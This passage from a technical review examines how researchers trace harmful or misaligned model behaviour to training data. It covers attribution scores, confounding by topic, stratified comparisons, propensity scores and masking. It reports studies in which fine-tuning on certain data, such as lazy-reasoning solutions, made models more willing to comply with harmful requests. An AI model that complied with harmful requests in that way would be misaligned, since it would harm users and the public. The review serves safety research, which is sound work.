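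They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of human-written dialogues on many subjects, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter did best here. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as the full dataset, 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

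These dialogues are much closer to a real corpus, but the result is harder to interpret. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from using only 5% of it. Training on a random 5% would show how much. The filter may also have removed conversations about crime or war along with the toxic ones, so part of the improvement could come from the change in subject matter.

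### Can a trait direction carry topic?

A common way to find a trait direction is to collect answers with and without the trait, average the activations for each set, and subtract. Anything else that differs between the two sets also enters the direction. For example, if the evil answers mention weapons more often than the others, the direction will partly measure talk of weapons. Asking the same questions for both sets makes the subjects more similar but not identical, since an evil answer to a question about noisy neighbours may still mention a weapon.

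Kowal and colleagues give an example that could reflect this problem. They grouped the opinions data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, most with a recognisable meaning. Their test answer recommended violent revenge, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The ordinary influence function gave its highest scores to features for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence favoured features for slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, and criminality.

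The second list clearly has more to do with evil, but slavery and race relations are still subjects. Almost all the influence in these groups came from harmful examples. The harmful answers may have expressed their harm through racism, in which case subject and trait would be hard to separate even in principle. Or the direction may respond to any discussion of race. An investigator could test this by scoring cruel answers about gardening and historical essays that condemn slavery. If the essays scored higher, the direction would be measuring topic more than evil.

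Kowal and colleagues also report that the top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature under the ordinary method. This ratio means little because one method measures a change in activations and the other a change in loss, which have different units.

### Tests with harmless look-alikes

A more direct way to check whether a method responds to subject is to add harmless documents on the same subject as the harmful ones. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples, taken from one of three datasets (ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench), among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They call this version homogeneous. In the heterogeneous version, they also added between 66 and 121 safe refusals of toxic requests. A refusal may discuss the Taliban's treatment of women but decline to help anyone imitate it.

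Each method ranked the training examples by their relation to a small set of known unsafe examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, and about 0.01 here if the ranking is random. The table gives averages over the three datasets, first without and then with the refusals.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
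|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| DataInf (influence function) | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | not run |
| EK-FAC (influence function) | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | not run |

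Every average fell, by between 0.12 and 0.40. The scores of the two influence functions fell by more than 40%, and with refusals present they did worse than simply comparing activations. Scores fell less for methods based on cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of gradients and not their size, than for those based on dot products.

Scores fell most on JailbreakBench. With the two smaller models, all the gradient methods scored at least 0.999 without refusals and between 0.37 and 0.60 with them. There were 70 unsafe examples and 100 refusals, so a method that ranked all 170 above the ordinary conversations, but ordered them at random, would score about 0.41. Both influence functions scored slightly below that. They evidently separated JailbreakBench material from ordinary conversations, but not answers that help with a harmful request from answers that refuse it. Jiao and colleagues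 suggest that the dataset's regular structure had made the original task easy, in which case the near-perfect scores mostly reflected format.

A few individual scores rose when the refusals were added. For example, the score for gradient similarity on ToxicChat rose from 0.106 to 0.362 for Pythia. Adding harmless examples to a fixed ranking can't raise a score, so the attribution scores behind the ranking must have changed, presumably because fine-tuning on the refusals changed the model.

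The scores of language models trained as safety judges fell much less. WildGuard, which Paulo and colleagues also used in their experiments, fell from 0.827 to 0.817, and Llama Guard from 0.782 to 0.766. ShieldGemma fell from 0.525 to 0.483, AEGIS from 0.332 to 0.314, and OpenAI's moderation tool from 0.269 to 0.253. GradSafe, a detector that compares gradients with those of known unsafe examples, stayed at 0.546, which is surprising because the other gradient methods fell so much.

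A judge that is better at detecting unsafe examples may still be worse at finding the ones that cause unsafe behaviour. It rates a document's text, so it would give the same rating whichever model had trained on it. Jiao and colleagues retrained models without the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. Removing LESS's choices left fewer severely unsafe answers than removing WildGuard's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxicChat, the rate fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS and to 27.3% with WildGuard, although WildGuard was better at detecting unsafe examples.

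These retraining results are noisy. For Pythia on JailbreakBench, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 38.7% to between 42.0% and 48.0% after every kind of filtering, so gaps of several points may be due to chance. Jiao and colleagues also retrained only on the data without refusals. With refusals included, the attribution methods and the judges would differ more in which data they flagged for removal, and retraining would be a more informative test, as it is in the studies that retrained OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

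The choice of known unsafe examples may matter even more than the refusals. In the main experiments, the known examples came from the same dataset as the hidden ones, so they shared its source and format. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe answers written by the fine-tuned Pythia model, detection became much less accurate. LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, no better than chance. Someone investigating a real incident starts with the model's own harmful answers and does not yet know which dataset to draw examples from. The high scores in the table may therefore overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

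### On-topic documents with the answer removed

Li and colleagues built FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles with variants of each. Some variants restate the facts in new words and count as correct sources. Others, called anti-documents, are look-alikes made by editing the original article. They keep its topic, name, style and much of its wording, but delete or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. Li and colleagues trained nine models on this text and then asked them short questions. An attribution method succeeds if a correct source is among the ten documents it ranks highest.

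On the benchmark, Li and colleagues compared eleven search methods, based on shared words or similar meaning, with two of their own, but did not test influence functions. Their SteerFuse method combines text similarity with a comparison of the model's activations. Their ScoringModel is a small network trained on labelled pairs of answers and sources. The incorrect pairs include anti-documents, so that the network learns not to rely on topic alone.

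They also reworded the questions by replacing words, adding a role-play scenario, surrounding them with irrelevant text, or asking them indirectly. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the nine models, using the best of the eleven search methods for each model and type of question.

| Question | Best search method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
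| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average fall from original | 23.0 | 33.7 | 31.3 |

ScoringModel performed best throughout, but rewording still reduced its successes by two-fifths. The anti-documents were present in every condition, so the falls measure the effect of rewording. Li and colleagues do not compare success with and without anti-documents, so FakeWiki cannot show whether they cause a drop like the one refusals caused in DATE-LM. ScoringModel also learned from thousands of examples with known sources, and such labels are not available for a harmful behaviour of unknown origin.

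Counting every anti-document as wrong is reasonable when the aim is to find the source of a fact, but less so when it is to find causes, because the models seem to have trained on the anti-documents too. An anti-document that repeats an invented person's name in the right setting could make the model more likely to answer questions about that person, just as sentences about Paris alone could help a model answer "Paris". Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but does not prove that the document caused it.

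### Removing what most documents share

Another fix is to remove the patterns that dominate gradients across the whole dataset. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) developed this method for choosing reasoning data and did not study harm. The task was to select the most useful solutions for a particular exam from about 93,000 worked mathematical solutions, given 50 example problems from past exams or similar collections.

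They found that the choice of exam had surprisingly little effect on the ranking. When they replaced the examples for AIME, an American competition, with unrelated mathematics problems that were about as long and as hard for the model, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one, so most of the ranking evidently depended on something other than the exam.

To find out what, they used principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which a set of gradients varies most. The top 50 directions, out of more than 16,000, accounted for between 86.7% and 89.4% of the variance for the five exams they studied. The first direction was closely related to the size of the gradient, and the first two to the length of the solution. Subject and source were much more weakly related to the leading directions. Length and gradient size were therefore the main distractions in this dataset,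 but the solutions were all mathematical, and subject could matter more in a mixed corpus.

DeGMatch subtracts the average gradient, deletes the top 50 directions, and matches what remains. Lee and colleagues tested it by trying to identify, from a ranking alone, which of the five exams had supplied the example problems. Accuracy was 56% with the original gradients, 57% after subtracting the average, and 71% after also deleting the top 50 directions, compared with 20% for guessing. The correlation with the ranking from the unrelated problems fell to 0.28, whereas deleting 50 random directions left it at 0.87.

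An alternative is to measure length and the other suspected confounders and correct for them statistically. Lee and colleagues tried this in an appendix, using solution length, the model's loss on the solution and gradient size. The corrections removed most of the relationship between score and length, but the correlation with the unrelated ranking remained between 0.70 and 0.79, so the gradients shared structure that none of these variables captured. Similarly, correcting for length and topic in a harmful corpus could easily leave most of the distortion in place.

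The practical benefit was modest. Models trained on DeGMatch's selections averaged 60.7% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 58.7% for choosing the longest solutions and 55.0% for choosing at random. In a smaller comparison, deleting the top directions added only 0.6 points beyond subtracting the average. Each selection had only one training run, so this difference could be noise. The problem may be smaller for the short answers used in emergent misalignment studies. The average gradient accounted for 43.8% of the gradient energy in long reasoning examples, but only 1.6% in ordinary instruction examples, which were typically 33 tokens long.

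Lee and colleagues call their gradients "deconfounded", but deleting the largest principal components is not an adjustment for confounders in the causal-graph sense. Those components are the directions with the most variance, whether or not they are related to the suspected feature or the outcome. A forum that contributed 2% of the documents might account for all the association between sarcasm and belittling answers, yet produce too little variance to appear in the top 50 components. Comparing documents within the same topic and format at least targets variables that investigators have reason to suspect.

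Deleting components could make confounding by topic worse. DeGMatch succeeded because its rankings became more sensitive to which exam the example problems came from, and exams differ partly by subject. This sensitivity is useful for choosing training data for an exam, but in an investigation of harm that uses political test questions, it could make the scores favour political documents more strongly.

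The method could also remove the difference between harmful examples and the rest, which is what the investigator is trying to find. Half the examples in Kowal and colleagues' fine-tuning data were harmful, and that difference might well be one of the largest sources of variation in the gradients, in which case removing the top components would remove it.

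## What does comparing within topics and sources fix, and when does it fail?

Attribution scores tend to favour documents that share a subject with the test question, and changing the scoring method has not reliably fixed this. Researchers can instead keep the scores and use stratification, which compares documents that have the suspected feature with documents that lack it within the same topic, source or length group (a stratum). This removes false differences between topics to the extent that the topic labels are accurate, but it does not correct for unlabelled confounders. It also requires documents with and without the feature in each stratum, and these quickly become scarce as the strata get narrower.

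### The adjusted estimate

Let X be 1 for a document with the feature and 0 for one without it. Let S be the document's stratum and Y its outcome, such as its attribution score or whether it gets a flag. Then

*adjusted effect = Σₛ P(S = s) × ( E[Y | X = 1, S = s] − E[Y | X = 0, S = s] )*

The formula multiplies the difference within each stratum by the stratum's share of the corpus and adds up the results. In the sarcasm example where topic hid a real effect, sarcasm raised the flagging rate by 20 points in politics and 2 points in cooking. The adjusted effect is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points, while the unadjusted difference was −0.3 points.

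The right weights depend on the question. The weights above give the effect of changing an entirely sincere corpus to an entirely sarcastic one, which no developer is likely to do. A developer might well rewrite the existing sarcastic documents as sincere ones, and almost all of those were about cooking. The effect of that change is only 2.1 points, calculated by weighting each topic by its share of the sarcastic documents.

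### What has to be true

The adjusted difference is a causal effect only if, within each stratum, documents with and without the feature do not differ in anything else that affects the outcome. If the sarcastic political documents come mostly from one forum, the forum could still explain the difference after stratifying by topic.

Errors in the labels also leave some confounding. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifiers that assign Wettig and colleagues' web categories are about 93.5% accurate for topic and 91.8% for format. Those figures come from pages that were fairly easy for the labelling model to classify, so accuracy on ambiguous pages is probably lower.

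Even a 6.5% error rate in topic labels can matter a good deal. Suppose a classifier mislabels that share of each topic in the original sarcasm example, where sarcasm had no effect. In the group labelled politics, the method would flag 19.1% of the sarcastic documents and 9.2% of the sincere ones, because many of those sincere documents would really be recipes. The adjusted effect would be about 2.7 points, much closer to the true value of zero than the unadjusted 9.5 points, but with enough documents it would still look like a firm finding.

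Each stratum also needs both sarcastic and non-sarcastic documents, a condition called overlap. If a stratum has no sarcastic documents, researchers can't estimate E[Y | X = 1, S = s] from it. They can either guess the missing value from other strata or drop the stratum, which limits their estimate to the rest of the corpus.

The last condition is that documents do not interfere with one another, meaning that the effect of one document does not depend on which others are in the corpus. Training data can easily violate this condition. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 contemptuous posts, and any 100 of them are enough to teach a model contempt. Deleting one post changes nothing, so an accurate influence score for each post would be zero, and so would the adjusted effect in every stratum. Yet deleting all 1,000 posts would remove the behaviour. Repeated text makes this redundancy likely. Matlin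 and colleagues count about 3.87 billion document slots in Olmo 3's training mix but only 1.26 billion different documents.

Even when all these conditions hold, the comparison still uses attribution scores, which include the method's errors. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, influence functions could barely distinguish harmful answers from refusals, so a comparison within that subject might find no effect of harmfulness only because the scores could not detect one.

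### Which variables to hold fixed

Researchers should not hold a mediator fixed, such as hostility that results from sarcasm, because this over-adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

In an invented example, sarcasm raises the share of hostile documents from 10% to 50%. A method flags 20% of hostile sincere documents and 2% of non-hostile sincere documents, and sarcasm adds one percentage point to each rate.

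*sarcastic: 0.5 × 21% + 0.5 × 3% = 12.0%*

*sincere: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%*

Sarcasm has an effect of 8.2 points, 7.2 of which work through hostility. Comparing only equally hostile documents excludes those 7.2 points, so it estimates the effect at 1 point.

A useful rule is to adjust for things settled before the author wrote the document, such as the website and usually the topic. Toxicity and quality ratings are riskier because they depend on the finished text. The model's loss on a document and the size of the document's gradient are also riskier. Lee and colleagues tried correcting for both, among other variables, when they ranked mathematical solutions. If deceptive documents produce large gradients because they are deceptive, correcting for gradient size would hide some of the effect of deception.

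Length is harder to classify. A forum may limit the length of its posts, which makes length part of the source, but a sarcastic reply may also be short because it is sarcastic. In such cases researchers can report the estimate with and without adjusting for length. If the two estimates are close, the choice of whether to adjust matters little.

Some variables predict the feature but have no other connection with the outcome. Splitting the data by these reduces overlap without removing any bias, so it is better to leave them out.

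The choice also depends on whether researchers want the isolated effect of sarcasm or its natural effect, which includes the effect of any hostility that comes with it. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) draws a similar distinction and studies the effect with a text's other attributes held fixed.

### Mapping abilities across 576 bins

Matlin and colleagues used web categories to study the whole pretraining corpus of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, though they studied abilities rather than harm. They asked which parts of the corpus helped the model on four tests: SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions that require reasoning; and two sections of MMLU, one covering knowledge of the social sciences and the other knowledge of science and engineering.

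Combining 24 topics with 24 formats gives 576 bins, the largest of which has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each bin, or every document in the 17 bins that had fewer, for a total of 5.68 million. The smallest bin, technical documentation about social life, had 436 documents. They computed a gradient-based attribution score for each document on each test and averaged the scores within each bin, because they considered single documents' scores too noisy to interpret.

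SocialIQA drew on different text from the other three tests. Matlin and colleagues report on their project page that SocialIQA's averages across the 576 bins correlated with those of the other tests at only 0.06 to 0.22, while the other tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Customer support about literature had the highest average of any bin for SocialIQA but a negative average for all the other tests.

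That category is unusual, and the full corpus contains only about 34,000 such documents, but equal sampling gave it as much weight as bins with millions. When the researchers instead weighted bins by their number of tokens, technical and tutorial bins made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. Both results may be right, since equal sampling shows which kind of document helps most on average, while token weighting shows which part of the corpus contributed most in total.

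An average for a bin does not hold anything fixed, since documents in a bin may share much besides topic and format. The researchers made the stratified comparison when they checked their scores by unlearning, which changes a finished model's weights until it predicts a chosen set of documents badly, while trying to preserve its predictions on others. For each topic and test, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. They repeated both with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs of runs per test. Any consistent difference between paired runs must come from something other than topic.

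| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents (median, in points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU science and engineering | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, the scores clearly contained information beyond topic. The evidence for this is weak for science and engineering and absent for the social sciences. On ARC-Challenge, the random documents did slightly more damage, but this is not strong evidence against the scores because unlearning hardly affected that test. In a separate set of 25 runs aimed at ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points (standard deviation 0.6).

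The random documents shared a topic with the high-scoring ones but not necessarily a format. For example, the most influential documents about literature may have been mostly customer support, while a random selection would cover many formats. Format could then account for some of the extra damage on SocialIQA. Unlearning within each of the 576 bins would test this, but Matlin and colleagues leave it to future work.

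Topic alone was a poor guide to which documents mattered for the model's accuracy. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus reduced accuracy about as much as unlearning documents from a typical topic, or more, so much of the loss seems to come from the unlearning procedure rather than the particular documents.

Nobody retrained Olmo 3 without the influential documents, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents the check as a test of what happens when researchers delete such data. The check used unlearning, which pushes a finished model away from a text and could damage an ability that the text never helped to create.

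Matlin and colleagues later repeated the study on two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. Unlearning again caused selective damage, but the map of influential bins differed for each corpus. A map of a harmful behaviour's sources might likewise apply only to the corpus it came from.

### A stratified check on misalignment

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied stratification to harmful behaviour. They had found that fine-tuning on worked mathematics problems could make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They suspected that the cause was lazy reasoning habits, such as looking for reasons to confirm a first guess without checking it.

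To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini edit the same worked solutions in two ways. One version added the lazy habits, and the other, the control, removed them. They told GPT-4o-mini to keep the final answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned eight models on each version and gave them 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as misaligned. Seven of the eight models had a higher misalignment rate after training on the lazy solutions than after training on the controls. The eighth, OLMo2-1B, showed almost no difference.

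The edits might also have changed the style of the solutions, so Yan and colleagues split the data by four measures of style and repeated the fine-tuning on the low and high parts of each split. They measured sentence complexity by the average depth of the grammatical structure, and formality by the density of connecting words typical of formal prose.

| Subset | Control | Lazy reasoning | Gap in points |
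|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 42.8% | 68.5% | 25.7 |
| Complex sentences | 38.8% | 64.9% | 26.1 |
| Less formal | 42.6% | 70.7% | 28.1 |
| More formal | 40.0% | 63.9% | 23.9 |
| Fewer long words | 41.7% | 62.8% | 21.1 |
| More long words | 39.6% | 69.0% | 29.4 |
| Shorter solutions | 40.1% | 66.6% | 26.4 |
| Longer solutions | 41.8% | 70.5% | 28.7 |

The gap persists in every subset. If the low and high parts are weighted equally, the adjusted gap is 25–28 points for each measure, so none of the four measures can explain much of it. The paper's text overstates the result. It reports a gap of 30–40 points and a variation of only 1–2 points between subsets, but the rates in the table vary by up to 7 points.

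The check is still limited, because it splits one measure at a time into two broad groups, and solutions within a group still vary in style. Word count may also be a consequence of the edits, since added rationalisations make solutions longer. Adjusting for it would then have made the gap smaller, so it is reassuring that the gap remained.

The experiment's design supports the result more than the stratification does, because both versions start from the same mathematics problems, so neither topic nor source can explain the gap. It remains unclear which feature caused it. The editor was instructed to produce a general style of misbehaviour, with overconfidence, vague justification and after-the-fact rationalisation given as examples. "Lazy reasoning" could therefore cover several different treatments. Neubrander and colleagues list the absence of such hidden versions of a treatment among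 the assumptions behind a causal estimate, because otherwise "the effect of lazy reasoning" has no single meaning.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the subject matter of the problems could cause misalignment. They kept the stories from a set of school mathematics problems but replaced each question with one the model could answer by copying a phrase from the story, such as a question about what a girl had sold to her friends. Across eight models, misalignment rose by an average of 5.3 points after training on the original problems and did not change after training on the copying version.

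The models varied widely around these averages. Misalignment rose by 7.2 points in Mistral-7B and 13.3 points in Mixtral-8x7B with the copying version, compared with 11.3 and 16.6 points with the original. For these two models, most of the increase must have come from something other than mathematical reasoning, perhaps from fine-tuning itself. Still, in every model, misalignment rose more with the original problems than with the copying version, by 3.3 to 10.9 points. The copying answers were much shorter, so length could have contributed to that difference.

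### When the cells are nearly empty

Yan and colleagues could examine one variable at a time because their edits had already kept topic and source equal. Anyone studying a web corpus has to hold several variables fixed at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 576 topic-format bins, 10 sources and 4 length groups, there are

*576 × 10 × 4 = 23,040 cells*

If 1,000 documents with a rare feature were spread at random across 23,040 cells, they would occupy about 980 cells and leave the other 96% without any. The formula requires a difference in every cell, so the researchers could not calculate the effect for the whole corpus.

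They could still estimate the effect for the kinds of document that have the feature by using only the occupied cells, provided those cells also contain documents without the feature. If 100,000 documents were spread at random, an occupied cell would have about four documents without the feature, and hardly any occupied cells would have none. With 10,000 documents, about two-thirds of the occupied cells would have none.

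Real corpora are far less even. Matlin and colleagues found that a proportional sample of 5.68 million documents would leave 426 of the 576 bins with fewer than 10,000 documents each, before any division by source or length. Sampling the same number from each bin helps, but it does not create documents with the feature. If one document in 1,000 has the feature, a bin of 10,000 contains about ten such documents, and the smallest bin probably contains none.

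Researchers can merge cells so that each contains more documents. Ignoring format would reduce the 23,040 cells to 960, with about one document with the feature in each, but format could then confound the comparison again.

### Propensity scores and matching

The usual way out is to replace the cells with a single number. A document's propensity score is the probability that a document with its characteristics has the feature:

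*e(z) = P(X = 1 | Z = z)*

where Z stands for all the confounders, such as topic, format, source and length. The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for Z removes confounding, adjusting for e(Z) does too. Suppose recipes on one blog and match reports in one newspaper both have a 5% chance of being sarcastic. Researchers can then pool them, because within the pool sarcasm is no more common among recipes than among match reports.

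They have to estimate the score, usually with a model that predicts the feature from the confounders. A simple model that gives each topic, format, source and length group its own effect needs about 60 parameters instead of a separate rate for each of 23,040 cells. It needs fewer because it assumes, for example, that being on a certain forum raises the odds of sarcasm equally for every topic. If this is wrong, some confounding remains.

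Researchers can then compare documents with similar scores or use the scores as weights. With weighting, a document with score e counts 1/e times if it has the feature and 1/(1 − e) times if it doesn't. A sarcastic document with a score of 0.05 counts as 20 documents, which makes up for how rare sarcasm is among documents of its kind. Poor overlap is still a problem, because it produces extreme weights. A sarcastic document with a score of 0.001 counts as 1,000 documents, and a few of these could determine the whole result.

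To prevent this, researchers often exclude documents with scores outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9, or move those scores to the nearest limit. Neither method suits a rare feature. If one document in 1,000 has the feature, almost all scores are below 0.1, so excluding those documents would remove almost the whole corpus. Researchers would first have to build a sample with similar numbers of documents with and without the feature, and their estimate would then describe that sample.

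Researchers can also use matching, which pairs each document that has the feature with one that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. They can choose the partner from the same topic and source, or compare texts by their shared words or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text's content. Embeddings might capture confounders that nobody thought to label, such as an author's expertise or the intended audience.

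### The confounder trap

An embedding good enough to capture these confounders will probably capture the feature as well, a problem Neubrander and colleagues call the confounder trap. They study how texts affect human readers, for instance whether positive reviews persuade people to buy a product. Product type is a confounder because books and films may differ in how often people buy them and how often reviewers praise them. The adjustment should account for product type but not for words such as "loved" and "hated", which define the feature, and an embedding of the full review represents both.

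Let b be a document's representation and e_b the propensity score calculated from it. If b reveals whether a review is positive, then e_b is close to 0 or 1 for every review. Positive and negative reviews then don't have similar scores, so they can't be compared, even if every type of product has plenty of both.

Neubrander and colleagues put a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R_b be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the feature from b. For any margin α between 0 and 0.5,

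*share of documents with e_b between α and 1 − α ≤ R_b ÷ α*

The best classifier guesses the likelier answer for each document, so its probability of being wrong is the smaller of e_b and 1 − e_b. For a document inside the range, that probability is at least α. If a share q of the documents is inside the range, the total error rate is at least q × α, and dividing by α gives the bound.

Suppose half the documents in a sample are deceptive and a classifier can identify them from their embeddings with 1% error. With α = 0.1, at most 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 10% of the documents have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If the error is 0.1%, at most 1% do. If the error is 10% or more, the bound is at least 100%, so it doesn't limit how many documents can be in that range.

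Researchers can therefore check overlap before they estimate anything by training a classifier to predict the feature from the representation and measuring its error on new documents. The best possible classifier would do at least as well, so a very low error is proof of poor overlap. The sample needs similar numbers of documents with and without the feature, because if only 1% have it, a classifier that always answers "no" is wrong only 1% of the time. A low error may occur because the embedding encodes the feature directly, or because the real confounders predict it almost perfectly, as on a forum where every post is sarcastic. The test does not distinguish these cases, and changing the representation could help only in the first.

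This problem is especially hard to avoid with training data. The feature label usually comes from a classifier that reads only the text, so any representation that preserves everything in the text also determines the label. Adjusting for everything in a document except the feature therefore requires some way to separate the feature from the rest of the text.

### Masking the feature

Erasing the feature from the embedding with LEACE can also remove information needed to adjust for confounders. LEACE removes all the information that a linear classifier could use to predict the feature, and confounders also predict the feature.

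Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define the feature before they compute the representation. "I loved this book" and "I hated this film" become "I … this book" and "I … this film", which still show the type of product. They prove that overlap still holds if the remaining text contains no information about the feature beyond what the confounders provide. In that case, if the true propensity scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so will the scores from the masked text.

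The test used simulated documents made of topics, with a known effect of 0.5. A topic model represented each document by the proportions of its topics. The table gives the average bias over 1,000 simulations for three standard ways of adjusting. Without any adjustment, the bias was 0.110.

| Adjustment | All words | LEACE | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.009 |
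| Regression on the topics | 0.019 | 0.110 | 0.009 |
| Both combined | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.009 |

With all the words included, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, and weighting removed little of the bias. Masking reduced that share to 1.7%. LEACE also restored overlap, but its estimates were no better than unadjusted ones. Regression did fairly well even with all the words, presumably because it can extrapolate where there is no overlap, which works when the simulated outcome is a linear function of the topics.

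A second test used about 13,500 real Amazon reviews of health products, 87% of them positive, with simulated outcomes. The representation came from DistilBERT, a small language model. Deleting words would have disrupted how the model processed the sentences, so the researchers replaced them with placeholders during training. This weakens the guarantee, because the placeholders themselves can carry information about the feature.

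For yes-or-no outcomes, masking reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak and from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. For numerical outcomes, it reduced the size of the bias from 0.61 to 0.04 in one setting and from 1.06 to 0.07 in the other. With masking, 87–98% of scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with only 2–6% for a method that used the full text. Masking had the lowest overall error in three of the four settings and the second lowest, by a small margin, in the other.

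Some features of this test favoured masking. The researchers took the confounders from the masked text, so none of them depended on the sentiment words. Their training procedure also penalised propensity scores outside the desired range and adjusted the penalty to keep about 90% inside it. The good overlap is therefore partly due to the penalty, so it isn't independent evidence that the placeholders worked, although masking and the penalty each helped when used alone. With strong confounding and yes-or-no outcomes, over 40% of the original bias remained.

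They also applied the method to 8,000 real complaints to a US financial regulator to test whether hedged language affected how promptly companies responded. The unadjusted difference was −0.033, and masking shrank it to −0.006, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.023. This shows that the choice of adjustment affects the estimate, but because the true effect is unknown, it doesn't show that masking gave the right answer.

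### Features with no vocabulary

Masking requires a list of words that define the feature. Such lists exist for positive sentiment and hedging, but not for most features that researchers blame for harmful behaviour. The sentence "This product is perfectly safe" is deceptive if the writer knows it is false and honest otherwise, but the words are the same in both cases. Code is often insecure because it lacks a check on the user's input, and a missing check can't be masked.

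Neubrander and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to features such as politeness if an analyst can find the passages that express them. For deception, a language model could mark the passages that made it call a document deceptive. If it marks too little, the deception may still be detectable in the embedding from the surrounding argument. Marking too much removes the document's topic, which is needed for the adjustment. In a fraudulent investment pitch, for example, the claims about returns are both the deception and the topic. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that words defining a feature may also carry information about confounders, and they leave open how errors in the word list affect the estimate.

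For deceptive intent, researchers may have to go back to coarse labels such as topic, source and length. These labels don't encode deception directly, so they usually preserve more overlap between deceptive and non-deceptive documents. But they miss most of the differences between documents, so a difference that remains after adjusting for them could still come from the writer's confidence, the intended audience or something else nobody labelled.

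## Can the effect be estimated from a finished model, without retraining?

Stratified comparisons of attribution scores inherit any errors in the scores. Researchers can avoid the scores by measuring what a finished model does and adjusting for confounders in its training data. They have done this for factual answers and memorised text, where each fact or document provides a separate comparison, but a harmful tendency that runs through all of a model's answers provides only one. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this approach to estimate which feature of the training data caused bias, toxicity or misalignment.

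### Three shortcuts to a factual answer

In 2022, Elazar and colleagues made an early attempt at this with masked language models, which fill in a blank. They asked why a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with a particular place. The model may have learned where he was born, but it may also use one of three shortcuts: repeating a sentence from its training data word for word (exact match), choosing the place that appears most often with the words "was born in", whoever the sentence is about (pattern-object co-occurrence), or choosing the place that appears most often alongside Obama's name, whatever the question (subject-object co-occurrence).

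They began by drawing a causal graph in which facts about the world affect which names appear together in text. Facts, names and wordings produce sentences, which make up the dataset used to train the model. The answer depends on the trained model and the prompt.

The graph determines what to hold fixed. "Paris" and "France" appear together in many sentences because Paris is the capital, and for the same reason the data probably contains the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". An estimate of the effect of exact match that ignored this would also include the effect of co-occurrence.

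| Shortcut | What the researchers compared | What they adjusted for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A wording of a fact that occurs in the data, and another wording of the same fact that does not | The wording, the fact, and how many sentences contain both names |
| Pattern-object co-occurrence | The most common object for a wording, and the next most common | Whether the complete sentence occurs in the data |
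| Subject-object co-occurrence | The most common object for a subject, and the next most common | How many sentences contain both names |

Each row of the data combines a subject, an object, a relation and a wording. The outcome is whether the model gave that object as its answer. In one example, "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences and with "Google" in 256. The model completed "Safari is a product of" with "Apple", so the Apple row scored 1 and the Google row scored 0. The estimated effect is the average difference between such rows, weighted by the adjustment formula.

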